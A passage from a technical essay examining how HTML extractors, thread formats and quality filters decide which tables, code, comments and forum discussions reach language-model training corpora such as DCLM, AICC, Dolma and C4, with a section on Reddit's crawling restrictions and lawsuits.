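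Two other groups found small differences between extractors. Gowtham and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters and measured average scores on nine tests of 44.0 for Resiliparse, 44.3 for Trafilatura and 44.7 for jusText. Yu and colleagues compared the same three tools and a fourth, model-based extractor. CORE scores differed by up to 1.9 points between extractors for models with 400 million parameters, but by only 0.3 points for models with 1.4 billion. The 1.9-point difference was probably real, since repeated runs of their smallest model varied by about 0.4 points.

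On this evidence, developers had some reason to treat the extractors as interchangeable. *The Pile* (2021), a paper on an open training corpus, had already noted that jusText discarded more than many other extractors. The corpus's developers chose jusText after looking at samples of its output, and did not see the discarding as a major drawback because Common Crawl is so large. That argument holds only if the discarded text resembles the text that remains, which is not the case for tables.

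### Tables

To study tables, Li and colleagues built a corpus called CC-Tables from pages with at least one substantial data table. They identified these pages from the original HTML so that the selection did not favour any extractor. The same pages produced 62 billion tokens with Resiliparse, 59 billion with Trafilatura and only 21 billion with jusText.

The Apple and Stanford researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on a mixture of 80% ordinary DCLM text and 20% CC-Tables, then tested them on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions that can be answered from a given table. They used 100 questions and presented each with its table in seven layouts, including Markdown, HTML and plain text separated by spaces.

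| Extractor for CC-Tables | Average score |
|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 11.9 |
| Trafilatura | 3.7 |
| jusText | 1.6 |
| No CC-Tables, twice the training | 1.1 |

JusText generally deletes tables, so its model was trained on the prose around thousands of tables but hardly any of the tables themselves. This explains why the model did little better than one trained without CC-Tables text.

Li and colleagues give the example of a fan site's table of moves for a Pokémon character. Trafilatura kept the column headings but lost most of the rows. Resiliparse kept the rows but ran some columns together, so that one move's power appears as "08080". A model can still learn from such a row that certain values belong to the same move.

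Trafilatura's Markdown layout may also have hurt performance. Li and colleagues mention Meta's observation that Markdown symbols can harm models trained mostly on web text. But a mismatch between training and test layouts cannot explain the gap, because the Resiliparse model did best in all seven layouts, including Markdown. The study did not train models on the same complete tables in both layouts, which would be needed to separate the effect of layout from that of lost cells.

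The test had only 100 questions, and these were single runs. But Resiliparse still led when the team changed the share of CC-Tables to 10% or 50%, scoring 10.1 and 12.4, while neither of the other extractors exceeded 3.7. Using Trafilatura for the ordinary web text as well did not improve its score.

Resiliparse damages tables too. Yu and colleagues found an aircraft specification in which it had fused the year of the first flight, the number built and the number in service into one string of digits. Better extraction could therefore presumably raise the Resiliparse model's 11.9.

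A loss of this size can easily go unnoticed in an average like CORE. If one of its 22 tasks had tested tables, a drop of 10 points on that task would have lowered the average by 10/22, or about 0.45 points, which is less than the variation between two runs on identical data. If none of the tasks requires a table, the average may not change at all.

Li and colleagues compared two finished models, DCLM-7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The models score almost the same on CORE, at 56.0 and 56.5, but 5.0 and 29.3 on WikiTableQuestions. They differ in much more than extraction, so this gap alone does not show what caused it. The researchers then repeated the final stage of DCLM-7B's training with 20% CC-Tables text extracted by Resiliparse, and averaged the new model's weights with the original's to protect its general abilities. The table score rose to 22.4, closing 72% of the gap, while CORE fell by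 only 0.3 points. Much of the weakness therefore came from missing training text that was available in the raw pages.

### Code

The three tools also treat code differently. JusText often deletes it, Trafilatura keeps some blocks but removes line breaks and indentation, and Resiliparse preserves the spacing better. Li and colleagues collected pages that mix code with explanation, such as tutorials, and added them either in the final stage of an existing model's training or from the start of a new model's. All the models also trained on ordinary source code. They were tested on HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs from descriptions.

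| Extractor for code pages | Added in the final stage | Added from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| Trafilatura | 24.0 | 18.6 |
| jusText | 21.4 | 16.1 |
| No code pages | 22.5 | 18.9 |

JusText did worst both times, and training on its version of the pages was worse than training on no code pages at all. A tutorial without its code takes up space in the training mixture, but a model can learn little about programming from it.

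Deleting code clearly did harm, but losing its line breaks and indentation had no consistent effect. Li and colleagues suggest that Resiliparse led slightly in the final-stage experiment because it preserves this spacing. But in that experiment the Trafilatura model scored higher on Python, the language in the test that depends most on indentation, by 28.0 to 26.7. It also led on Python in the other experiment. Perhaps the models had learned correct indentation from the ordinary source code.

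### Comments, forums and images

Li and colleagues did not measure comments, images or the opinions a model expresses. Their corpora probably differ in how many comments they contain, since Trafilatura includes recognised comment sections by default. CORE and MMLU are of little help in judging the effect of that difference, because a model can give the accepted answers to exam questions without having been trained on arguments about disputed questions.

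The table results make it plausible that removing comments also does hidden harm, but they don't establish it. A model learns to read tables almost entirely from tables. Arguments and rebuttals also appear in articles, books and papers, so a model trained without comment sections may still learn about both sides of a dispute.

Among the tables that passed the first selection rules for CC-Tables, the team found clothing size charts, empty calendars and the landing pages of forums. They trained a classifier to reject such tables, and its negative examples included tables from web addresses containing "forum" or "forums". This was sensible for a corpus of data tables, because a list of threads contains little data, but it makes CC-Tables a poor place to look for discussion. The main comparison did not use the classifier, so the 61% figure is unaffected.

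Comparing the three extractors cannot show the effect of losing something that all three remove, such as the pictures themselves. Some image descriptions did remain, such as "Bag TM Poison Sprite.png" in the Resiliparse text of the Pokémon table, which looks like alt text. This suggests that the version of Resiliparse used for DCLM kept alt text by default, although here the description is only a file name.

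## Extraction by a language model: the AICC corpus

JusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse select text using rules that programmers wrote. Ma and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used a small language model instead. They ran their tool, MinerU-HTML, on two Common Crawl snapshots to make AICC, a multilingual corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens. They classed comments and forum posts as main content in their guidelines, so AICC should contain discussion that other corpora lack. There is less evidence that the new extractor leads to better models.

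### How the model selects text

MinerU-HTML first simplifies the page. It deletes elements that rarely hold main content, such as `style`, `script`, `header` and `aside`, and removes every attribute except class and id. It then splits the page into blocks wherever a browser would start a new line, but keeps each table or list whole. Finally, it shortens long blocks, for example by keeping only the first 200 characters of a paragraph, since that is usually enough to tell an article from a menu. These steps shrink the average page from 44,706 tokens to 5,735.

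The 0.6-billion-parameter model labels each block "main" or "other". Ma and colleagues trained it on 870,945 pages that a much larger model had labelled. The program builds its output from a second copy of the page, which is divided into the same blocks but not shortened, and keeps only the blocks that the model labelled "main".

MinerU-HTML's model labels each block of a page instead of writing out the cleaned text, so it can't skip or make up a sentence while copying. The software allows only the two labels for each block and adds the numbers and punctuation in the output itself. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) describes a similar design for AI agents that look up answers on the web. Its model returns only the positions of relevant passages. A wrong label can still change what a page conveys, for example by removing a reader's objection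 but keeping the author's reply.

The program then sorts the selected content into types, such as paragraph, formula, code and image, and converts it to Markdown. A developer can leave out a whole type at this stage. Ma and colleagues mention leaving out images when the text is for training a language model, but don't say whether they did so for AICC.

### One page for each template

Running the model on every page would take too much GPU time. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same laboratory about another version of the tool, reports a speed of 3.08 pages per second on one A100 GPU. At that rate, one GPU would need about 3,100 years to process 300 billion pages.

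Most sites generate their pages from a few templates, so the articles on a news site have almost the same HTML structure. Ma and colleagues group the pages of each subdomain by structure and run the model on one page per group, chosen for its variety of elements. The program turns the model's labels into rules about which positions in the page to keep, and applies these rules to the rest of the group without running the model again. The 300 billion pages form about 1.2 billion groups, so the model processes 0.4% of the pages. Processing these would take one GPU about 12 years, or a thousand GPUs less than a week.

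The shortcut could lose comments, because if the chosen page has none, its labels give no guidance on the comment sections of the other pages. Choosing a page with many kinds of element makes this less likely. Ma and colleagues state that the rules preserve the quality of page-by-page extraction, but they don't publish scores comparing the two methods.

### Comments, names and images

The annotation guidelines for the laboratory's benchmark define main content as text that people wrote, including "article bodies, user comments, and Q&A posts". They exclude usernames and timestamps. Liu and colleagues' published prompt for labeling training pages has similar rules. On forum pages, everything users wrote is "main", including quotes and images. Usernames, times, likes, votes and "floor numbers", which give a post's position in the thread, are "other". Images embedded in an article are "main".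 Captions have no rule of their own, but they should qualify as part of the article. Doubtful cases must be marked "other".

These rules preserve what people wrote but remove much of the evidence of who was answering whom. A post that begins "#12 is wrong" is hard to follow once the posts have no numbers, and without names a reader can't tell that two posts came from the same person. A reply that quotes the sentence it disputes keeps some of this context.

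Some comments never reach the model because the simplifying step deletes anything inside `aside`, which some sites may use for their comment sections. Liu and colleagues describe a broader version of this step that also removes `footer` and `nav`, hidden elements, and elements whose class or id contains words like "header" or "footer". This version could delete replies that stay hidden until the reader clicks "show more". They apply these deletions to both copies of the page, so no label can restore the text. Ma and colleagues describe the second copy as unmodified, but the program selects only labelled blocks, so a deleted comment section should still be missing from the output.

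MinerU-HTML may also drop headlines, since many blogs put them in an element with a label like "entry-header". On the invented page about AI agents, it might keep all three comments, including the author's promise to correct the headline, but lose the headline. Anyone could check this by running the tool, which is available from PyPI's *MinerU-HTML* page.

### Benchmark scores

Ma and colleagues tested MinerU-HTML on 7,887 pages, 90% of them drawn at random from Common Crawl and the rest from popular sites. One annotator marked the main content of each page, a second corrected the result, and an inspector settled any disagreements. The overall score is an F1 based on how many five-word sequences the output shares with the annotated text. MinerU-HTML scored 81.8 out of 100 and Trafilatura 63.6.

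For formulas, code and tables, the team used a subset of 545 pages. For formulas and code, the score is

1 − (number of character edits needed to match the reference / length of the longer text)

and the table score applies the same idea to the arrangement of rows and cells.

| Element | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Formulas | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
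| Tables | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

A tool with a low score here may still have kept the content. Resiliparse often loses the Markdown symbols that mark the start and end of a code block. If the scoring program finds code by these symbols, a tool that returned every line of code without them would score close to zero. Resiliparse also scores almost nothing on tables, yet Li and colleagues found its tables were far more useful for training than Trafilatura's.

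MinerU-HTML also had an advantage on the laboratory's own benchmark, because the laboratory used similar rules for the training labels and the benchmark. On the older benchmark that Bevendorff and colleagues assembled, MinerU-HTML led Trafilatura by only 80.0 to 78.3. That benchmark excludes comments, so a tool that keeps them may lose points.

Liu and colleagues give scores by type of page, from a slightly different set of 7,809 pages.

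| Page type | Dripper | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | jusText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 0.957 | 0.833 | 0.768 | 0.565 |
| Comment section | 0.831 | 0.540 | 0.483 | 0.514 |
| Forum | 0.858 | 0.592 | 0.716 | 0.565 |

Dripper's lead over Trafilatura is more than twice as large on comment sections and forums as on news. Trafilatura's comment option could explain part of this difference, but neither paper reports how the team set it. JusText scores low overall, but it is the only older extractor that scores higher on conversational pages (0.523) than on the whole benchmark (0.478). This fits the expectation that jusText keeps many comments.

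Long discussions are still a problem for Dripper. Its model can take in at most 32,000 tokens, and Liu and colleagues scored it zero on longer pages. They also tested a variant that switches to Trafilatura when a page is too long or the model finds no main content. This raised the overall score by 1.5 points out of 100 and the score on comment sections by 4.5, which suggests that discussions exceed the limit more often than other pages. The variant still depends on Trafilatura's rules for the longest threads.

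### The training comparison

Ma and colleagues extracted the same two snapshots from 2023 with MinerU-HTML and with Trafilatura, then applied identical filters and deduplication to both versions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 62 billion tokens of each version. Across 13 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, the model trained on MinerU-HTML text averaged 50.82% and the model trained on Trafilatura text averaged 49.74%, a gap of 1.08 points. The gap was largest on general knowledge, at 1.93 points.

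The team does not report any repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance. But it does give scores at 15 points during training, of which these are the last five:

| Tokens so far (billions) | MinerU-HTML text | Trafilatura text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.1 | 49.43 | 49.19 | 0.24 |
| 50.3 | 50.43 | 49.49 | 0.94 |
| 54.5 | 49.61 | 49.65 | −0.04 |
| 58.7 | 50.64 | 49.82 | 0.82 |
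| 62.9 | 50.82 | 49.74 | 1.08 |

The MinerU-HTML model's score fell by 0.82 points and then rose by 1.03 within these five measurements, changes about as large as the final gap of 1.08. The average gap over all 15 measurements is 0.66 points, which is probably a better estimate of the benefit. MinerU-HTML text was ahead in 14 of the 15, which suggests a real advantage, but all the measurements come from the same two runs, so a single lucky start could affect many of them.

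Liu and colleagues report the same averages for Dripper, so their paper describes the same experiment and does not replicate it. In the only independent test, Yu and colleagues compared Dripper with three other extractors, and their larger models scored almost the same with all four. They used different tests and less than half as much training text, so their result does not refute the Shanghai result, but it makes a large general benefit less likely.

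MinerU-HTML may be more useful for the amount of text it recovers. After filtering, its text came to 372 billion tokens, 17% more than Trafilatura's 317 billion. The training comparison used equal amounts from each, so it did not test the value of the extra text. Ma and colleagues also had a language model judge 10,000 pairs of extracted pages, and estimate from its verdicts that it would prefer AICC's version for 72% of pages. However, the judge's preference depended heavily on length. It chose AICC's version in 75% to 98% of cases when that version was longer, and usually chose Trafilatura's when AICC's was shorter.

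None of this isolates the effect of comments, because the two versions also differ in tables, formulas and layout.

### Equations in scripts and images

A web page can store an equation as LaTeX, a typesetting language that a script turns into symbols; as MathML, a set of HTML-like tags; or as a picture. Common Crawl often lacks the scripts and stylesheets that a page needs to display its equations. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, gives an example from a physics textbook. An earlier extraction method dropped the formula *d*/*k* after "of" in one sentence, leaving "The ratio of will thus be large for a good insulator".

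MinerU-HTML looks for the notation used by MathJax and KaTeX, two common scripts for displaying equations, and puts the LaTeX between dollar signs. Some MathJax pages keep their LaTeX inside `script` elements, which the simplifying step deletes. The program could still recover such an equation from the second copy of the page if that copy is unmodified, as Ma and colleagues describe it, but the equation may be lost if the deletions apply to both copies. The formula score of 0.94 suggests that most equations survive. Neither Shanghai paper describes a way to recover an equation from a picture.

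The NVIDIA team first renders each page with Lynx, a text-only browser that preserves the layout of code and equations. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then removes menus and rewrites all the equations in LaTeX. Because neither program processes images, this method can recover an equation stored as an image only if the page also contains a text version, such as alt text.

Lynx also keeps some information about other images. Its version of the physics page includes a description and caption for a picture of fibreglass insulation, both missing from the earlier extraction. When a page has only a file name for an image, Lynx may print the file name, as it did for a picture at the top of a programming blog.

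The resulting corpus has 133 billion tokens, and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes it as part of the training data for a released model. To test it, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues continued training an eight-billion-parameter model on data that was 30% mathematical text. After 300 billion tokens, the model scored 44.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained on two earlier corpora, FineMath and MegaMath, scored 34.6 and 31.6. On one programming test, the model trained on the new corpus scored 43.5 and the FineMath model scored 29.2, although the team hadn't set out to collect code.

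These gains are far larger than AICC's, but they can't all be credited to extraction, because the corpora also differ in size and page selection. Filling 30% of the mixture required 90 billion tokens, so the model trained on FineMath would have gone through its 34 billion tokens more than twice. Repetition cannot explain the lead over MegaMath, which has 264 billion tokens. Better extraction probably accounts for part of that lead.

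Phi-4 writes the final text, so unlike MinerU-HTML's model it can alter what people wrote. Another language model rated 100 pages from 0 to 3. The new corpus scored highest for preserving equations (2.55) and code (3.00), but its score for faithfulness to the source was 2.44, below FineMath's 2.63. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute this to Phi-4 compressing or rewriting details. The rating model treated Lynx's output as the original, so the scores do not reflect anything Lynx left out.

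Discussion forums are among the corpus's largest sources, and one of them, mathhelpforum.com, supplies 8.4% of the documents. A typical thread might contain a student's wrong attempt, an objection and a corrected solution. If Phi-4 merged these into one clean solution, the training text would be easier to read but would no longer show how someone found the mistake. The team did not measure whether Phi-4 does this.

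### Selecting and rewriting in one model

A later tool, ReScraper, combines selection with limited rewriting. Yu and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to remove boilerplate, using Dripper's output as examples. The model then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites each page. Editing only removes text. The model rewrites pages that contain useful information but are too messy to repair by deletion, and its instructions list forum answers as a typical case. Rewritten pages make up about 11% of the corpus, or 0.82 billion of its 7.44 billion tokens.

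Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.3 on CORE when trained on ReScraper's text, and 25.2 when Yu and colleagues left out the rewritten pages. That gap is about five times the typical variation between repeated runs of their smallest model, so rewriting probably helps. Yu and colleagues also found that the rewritten pages were close in meaning to their sources, with an average similarity of 0.89 out of 1, but a page could still score high if the rewriting dropped one short objection.

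ReScraper can also hide that an image is missing. In a blog post about house prices, it deleted an instruction to click the chart for a larger version. The instruction was useless without the chart, but it indicated that the post had contained one.

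## Keeping or breaking up Reddit threads: the Dolma experiment

An extractor has to work out a forum's reply structure from its HTML, but a Reddit data dump already links the comments to one another. Developers who use the dump can keep a thread whole, cut it into shorter dialogues, or make every comment a separate document. Soldaini and colleagues tried all three when they built Dolma and got the best benchmark scores from separate comments. They used that format for the finished corpus, which has 377 million Reddit documents containing 89 billion tokens, about 3% of the corpus's tokens.

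### What a thread adds to its words

A thread shows who is replying to whom and whether someone later withdrew a claim. Votes roughly show how other readers received each reply.

Researchers who study online abuse already treat this context as part of a comment's meaning. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) uses a dataset of about 25,000 Reddit comments, labeled by annotators who could read the whole preceding thread. One label is "counter speech", which may look abusive on its own when a comment repeats an insult to condemn it. The context can also be long, as the training conversations average 22 comments and some have more than 400.

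### One exchange in three formats

In this invented thread, someone posted a link with the title "Survey: AI experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10%". The same person wrote comments 1 and 3.

| Comment | Answers | Votes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The post | 210 | The 10% is an average, and a few people who answered 90% pulled it up. The median is only 3%. |
| 2 | Comment 1 | 95 | Where did you find that? It isn't in the article. |
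| 3 | Comment 2 | 12 | In the appendix, but I misread it. 3% is the median for this decade. For the century it's 8%. |
| 4 | Comment 1 | 60 | The "few people who answered 90%" may be the ones who have thought about it most. |
| 5 | The post | 2 | They asked 4,000 people and only 300 replied. |

Soldaini and colleagues' first format, atomic content, makes the post and each comment a separate document, so this thread becomes six documents. The second format, partial threads, joins comments into a dialogue up to a maximum depth but leaves the post separate. The paper doesn't give the depth or explain what happens to side branches. If the limit allows three levels, comments 1, 2 and 3 should be in one document.

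The full-thread format puts everything into one document and uses indentation, as in computer code, to show the depth of each comment:

```
Survey: AI experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10%
    The 10% is an average, and a few people who answered 90% pulled
    it up. The median is only 3%.
        Where did you find that? It isn't in the article.
            In the appendix, but I misread it. 3% is the median for
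            this decade. For the century it's 8%.
        The "few people who answered 90%" may be the ones who have
        thought about it most.
    They asked 4,000 people and only 300 replied.
```

The formats preserve different references:

| Reference | Separate documents | Partial threads | Full thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 10%" in comment 1 is the figure in the title | Lost | Lost | Kept |
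| "That" in comment 2 is the 3% median | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Comment 3 corrects comment 1 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Comment 4 disputes comment 1 | Only the quoted words remain | Depends on the treatment of branches | Kept, through indentation |
| "They" in comment 5 ran the survey | Lost | Lost | Kept |

The correction is hardest to follow when each comment becomes a separate document. Comment 1 makes sense alone and sounds confident, so a model can learn from it that the median is 3%. Comment 3 still contains the right figure, but nothing connects it to the survey or to the mistake. Comment 4 keeps more of its context because its author quoted the disputed words. None of the three formats, as the paper describes them, includes the votes.

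### How the experiment worked

For each format, Soldaini and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on up to 150 billion tokens. The models could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. The description of the experiment does not specify whether they trained on Reddit text alone or on a mixture, so it is unclear how much of the training text differed between formats.

The team based its decisions on a suite of eight multiple-choice and yes/no datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt. For the thread comparison, the paper plots results on six:

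- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation.
- PIQA tests practical knowledge of physical objects.
- WinoGrande asks what a pronoun refers to.
- ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and SciQ contain science questions.

Soldaini and colleagues concluded that separate documents led to better performance than either kind of thread. They published the results as curves over training, without a table of scores. The main text shows only the HellaSwag curve, and the appendix contains the others. The paper also reports no repeated runs for this comparison, so the ranking is clearer than how large the advantage is or whether it would recur.

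The appendix also plots perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, on sources that include 4chan, Gab and a group of nine other forums. These sources are more relevant to discussion threads than science questions are, but a model can predict forum text well because it has learned the slang and usual topics, without using the reply structure.

### Why separate documents may have won

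Soldaini and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. In the main text, they suspect that the artificial formatting of combined threads hurt training. In the appendix, they suggest that the thread formats might bring in undesirable content, "such as short and repeated comments". They leave both ideas for future work.

The second explanation is a possible flaw in the comparison. Dolma's filters remove comments under 500 characters, roughly 80 to 100 words, and deduplication removes whole Reddit documents that repeat others. If the team applied such rules to each finished document in the experiment, the length filter would remove a one-line joke stored as a separate document but could keep it inside a thread. Deduplication would also miss a stock reply copied into a thousand threads, because the threads around it differ. The separate documents would then have contained better text, and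 the result would be weak evidence about the effect of reply structure. The paper does not specify which filters ran before the comparison, so this is only a possibility.

A fairer test would select the comments first and then arrange the same ones in three ways. The selection would have to compromise on minimum length by keeping short comments that draw a substantial reply. A strict minimum would delete "Where did you find that?" and leave comment 3 without the question it answers.

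The models' 2,048-token window may also have put full threads at a disadvantage. Dolma's Reddit text averages about 3.8 bytes per token, so the window holds around 7,800 characters, or 15 comments of the minimum length. A typical thread would fit, but in a large one the post would be outside the window when the model processed later comments. The models also used ALiBi, a method that gives distant text less weight. In a full thread, a comment's parent can be far back if a long side branch comes between them. Current models have much longer windows, and *Olmo 3* describes a separate training stage for long context, so a new experiment could avoid this problem.

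There is also a good case for making each comment a separate document. A comment of more than 500 characters often makes sense without its thread, and a developer can judge it separately and keep it without the jokes around it. Separate comments may be enough for a corpus intended to teach facts and fluent English.

Like CORE and MMLU, however, these benchmarks don't test whether a model can tell who conceded a point, how one person understood another's objection, or whether people disagree about a subject. The choice of test also mattered in another of the paper's experiments, in which Soldaini and colleagues trained models with different amounts of computer code. On bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles, the model without code scored 0.0 and the one with 5% code scored 8.8. But on ordinary web text, several mixtures with different amounts of code gave similar perplexity. Threads might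 have a comparable benefit that these benchmarks don't detect, but nobody has established one.

The result therefore shows only that, at this size and with these versions of the data, breaking up threads helped on tests of general knowledge and common sense. It is not evidence that models learn nothing from replies.

### What the finished corpus keeps

Dolma's final filters would remove the whole invented exchange, because they require at least 500 characters for comments and 400 for posts, and all five comments and the post are shorter. Comment 5 would also be removed for having fewer than three votes, even though it raises the serious objection that a survey with a 7.5% response rate may not represent the people it asked.

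Soldaini and colleagues justify the vote rule by noting that low scores are more common for comments deep in a thread and for content likely to provoke emotional arguments. Both are sensible reasons to remove noise. But people who argue a point to a conclusion also do so deep in a thread, so the rule probably removes some concessions along with the quarrels, though how many is unknown.

The corpus does keep the thread identifier of each Reddit document as metadata. A developer could use it to regroup the surviving comments from a thread, though the deleted ones would leave gaps. The identifier alone doesn't show which comment replied to which.

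### Other ways to lay out a tree

Dolma's filtering code came from a project that needed reply structure. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) describes software that turns Reddit threads into examples, each with a reply and the conversation that led to it. The software produced 727 million examples from 3.7 billion comments in 256 million threads, about one for every five comments. These examples suited systems that learn to choose a good response. Soldaini and colleagues adapted the filters for text without the preceding conversation.

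The Reddit data used to train BlenderBot, an early Facebook chatbot, also kept replies with the comments before them. Meta later reused that data for its OPT model, but kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread. According to Soldaini and colleagues, this reduced the dataset by 66%. In the invented thread, this method would keep comments 1, 2 and 3, including the correction, but remove the other two objections.

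A chain is easy to read in order, but a tree contains several chains. Writing out every chain in the invented thread would include the post three times and comment 1 twice. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a way to avoid this repetition. The Falcon team laid out each tree depth-first, so that every branch ran to its end before the next began, and used an attention mask, which controls the earlier text a model can use at each point. For comment 4, the mask would allow the post and comment 1 but hide comments 2 and 3. The position numbers followed depth in the tree, so that each chain was numbered as continuous text.

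This method repeats nothing and needs no indentation, which removes one of the suspected causes of Dolma's result, but the Falcon team's "cursory experiments" still found no benefit on tests without worked examples. This is modest evidence that clumsy formatting was not the only problem, although the tests share the weakness of Dolma's benchmarks. The team still devoted 5% of the training mixture to conversations from Reddit, Stack Overflow, Hacker News, chat logs and YouTube subtitles, hoping they would help with uses that its tests did not cover.

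In another, more encouraging Falcon experiment, the team searched web text for arguments, identified by a high density of transition words, and for conversations, identified by turns between users. Training on this text improved test scores significantly, but there was very little of it, and the main models started training before the search could cover all of Common Crawl. The paper gives no separate figures for arguments and conversations, so either could account for the gain.

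*Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (2021) describes a simpler format. The developers took posts from Flashback, a large Swedish forum, and began each record with the forum section and thread title. They replaced usernames with numbered tags and marked quotations with the tag of the person quoted. Each record was limited to 400 tokens, which split up long threads, so the model usually lacked the full context. The quotations restored some of it. In the published sample, someone asks whether to cool a processor with air or water, and the reply repeats the question before answering it.

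At the opposite extreme, one Japanese web corpus excludes the forum 5ch by host name, which removes the forum's careful exchanges along with its abuse.

### Later experiments with forum text and dialogue

No later study appears to have repeated Dolma's comparison with larger models or better tests. *OLMoE* (2024) reports the closest follow-up, which added Dolma's Reddit data and FLAN, a collection of tasks with instructions, to a strong web mixture. The additions brought no consistent gains, and the developers had no strong intuition about why. The Reddit data presumably consisted of separate posts and comments, as in Dolma, so the test could not show whether whole threads would have done better.

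A small experiment on conversations between children and their caregivers gives a better idea of what the usual benchmarks miss. Developers often split such transcripts into isolated sentences before training models on them, much as Dolma splits threads. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) instead kept three consecutive turns together and tagged each speaker. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of this dialogue and compared it with a baseline whose training text was not all dialogue.

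| Test | Dialogue model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (BLiMP) | 56.1 | 72.2 |
| Telling a child's real reply from a random one with as many words | 64.3 | 58.1 |

Guessing would score 50 on both tests. The dialogue model hardly beat chance on grammar but was better at recognising which reply belonged to a conversation. Someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that dialogue is poor training data.

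The baseline's training text differed in content as well as reply structure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reply structure. The dialogue model may have learned what parents and children talk about, which would help it reject a random reply. Padovani and colleagues would need to train another model on the same sentences in shuffled order to separate the two effects. Children's conversations are also very different from arguments about AI, so the result mainly shows that a model can improve on one kind of test while getting worse on another.

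### Who can still collect Reddit threads

Dolma's Reddit data came from Pushshift, a project that published monthly dumps of posts and comments. The dumps Soldaini and colleagues used end in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, so they miss almost all of Reddit's discussion of later AI systems. Pushshift no longer distributes them because Reddit changed the terms of its data service, though unofficial copies remain available.

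Crawling is no longer an easy substitute. Since July 1, 2024, Reddit has barred crawlers in general through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes a court filing in which SerpApi, a company that Reddit is suing for scraping, alleges that Google receives a different file that permits crawling. Microsoft confirmed that Bing stopped crawling Reddit on July 1, and a consultancy found the separate file three days later. SerpApi also alleges that Reddit cut off the Internet Archive in August 2025 after promising it an exemption.

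A public crawler that obeys the general file should therefore collect no new Reddit threads, and no extractor or thread format can make up for that. A company with a licence may still get them. Open corpora are at a particular disadvantage because a licence to train on the posts does not necessarily include the right to publish them.

Courts have not settled the legal consequences of scraping without permission. Reddit accuses Anthropic of using its posts to train Claude, and in March 2026 a federal judge returned the case to a California state court. That order decided only where the parties will argue the case (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The case matters to corpus builders because Reddit's claims concern contract terms and methods of access, whereas fair use is a defence to copyright claims. In Reddit's case against SerpApi, a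 court dismissed three of Reddit's claims in July 2026 but let others proceed, including one for bypassing technical barriers. SerpApi filed antitrust counterclaims the following month.

Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes such suits as part of companies' efforts to restrict access to the web and charge for it. Reddit argues that it is protecting its users' privacy choices. This concern has some merit because a copied dump can preserve a post after its author deletes it. But privacy alone does not explain why Reddit lets one search company crawl the site while blocking its rivals.

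Reddit's users keep ownership of what they write and give the company a non-exclusive licence, so they could offer their own posts to an open corpus, but not other people's replies. A corpus built on permission from individual users would therefore tend to contain comments without the conversation around them, as Dolma's chosen format does.

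## Which discussions survive filtering: the C4 and WebOrganizer audits

A discussion that survives crawling and extraction can still fail a quality filter. Researchers have examined part of the text that C4's 2019 rules removed. For two newer filters, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, researchers have measured the share of comment sections and forums before and after filtering. FineWeb-Edu's filter roughly halved the share of comment sections, while DCLM's raised it by half.

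### C4's line rules

C4 comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4's developers deleted every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a closing punctuation mark. They also discarded documents that had fewer than five sentences or contained a word from a blocklist.

The line rules are good at removing menus, since "About us" fails both of them. They also affect captions and comments, as these invented lines show:

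| Line | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents by year | Deleted | No closing punctuation |
| Reported incidents rose fivefold in two years. | Kept | – |
| Source? | Deleted | Only one word |
| Where did you find that? | Kept | – |
| alex92, 3 hours ago | Deleted | No closing punctuation |
| No, the median is 3% | Deleted | Ends in a percent sign |
| You're right, I'll fix it. | Kept | – |

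If the last three lines came from one thread, C4 would keep the author's concession but drop the objection that prompted it and the objector's name.

C4's end-punctuation rule deletes all of a careful 200-word comment if the comment forms a single line and the writer forgets the last full stop or ends with a link to the evidence. Captions are probably at greater risk because many are phrases rather than sentences. Dodge and colleagues did not count how many captions or comments the line rules removed, so the size of this loss is unknown.

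### C4's blocklist

Dodge and colleagues measured the blocklist's effect by comparing C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the blocklist. The list originally kept obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes ordinary words such as "sex".

The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%. But the number of tokens fell by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The average removed document therefore had about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, which probably put pages with many comments at particular risk. If each comment had a 1% chance of containing one, the blocklist would remove a page with 40 comments with probability

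1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

and the article would go with the comments. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how one person's swearing could delete everyone else's argument.

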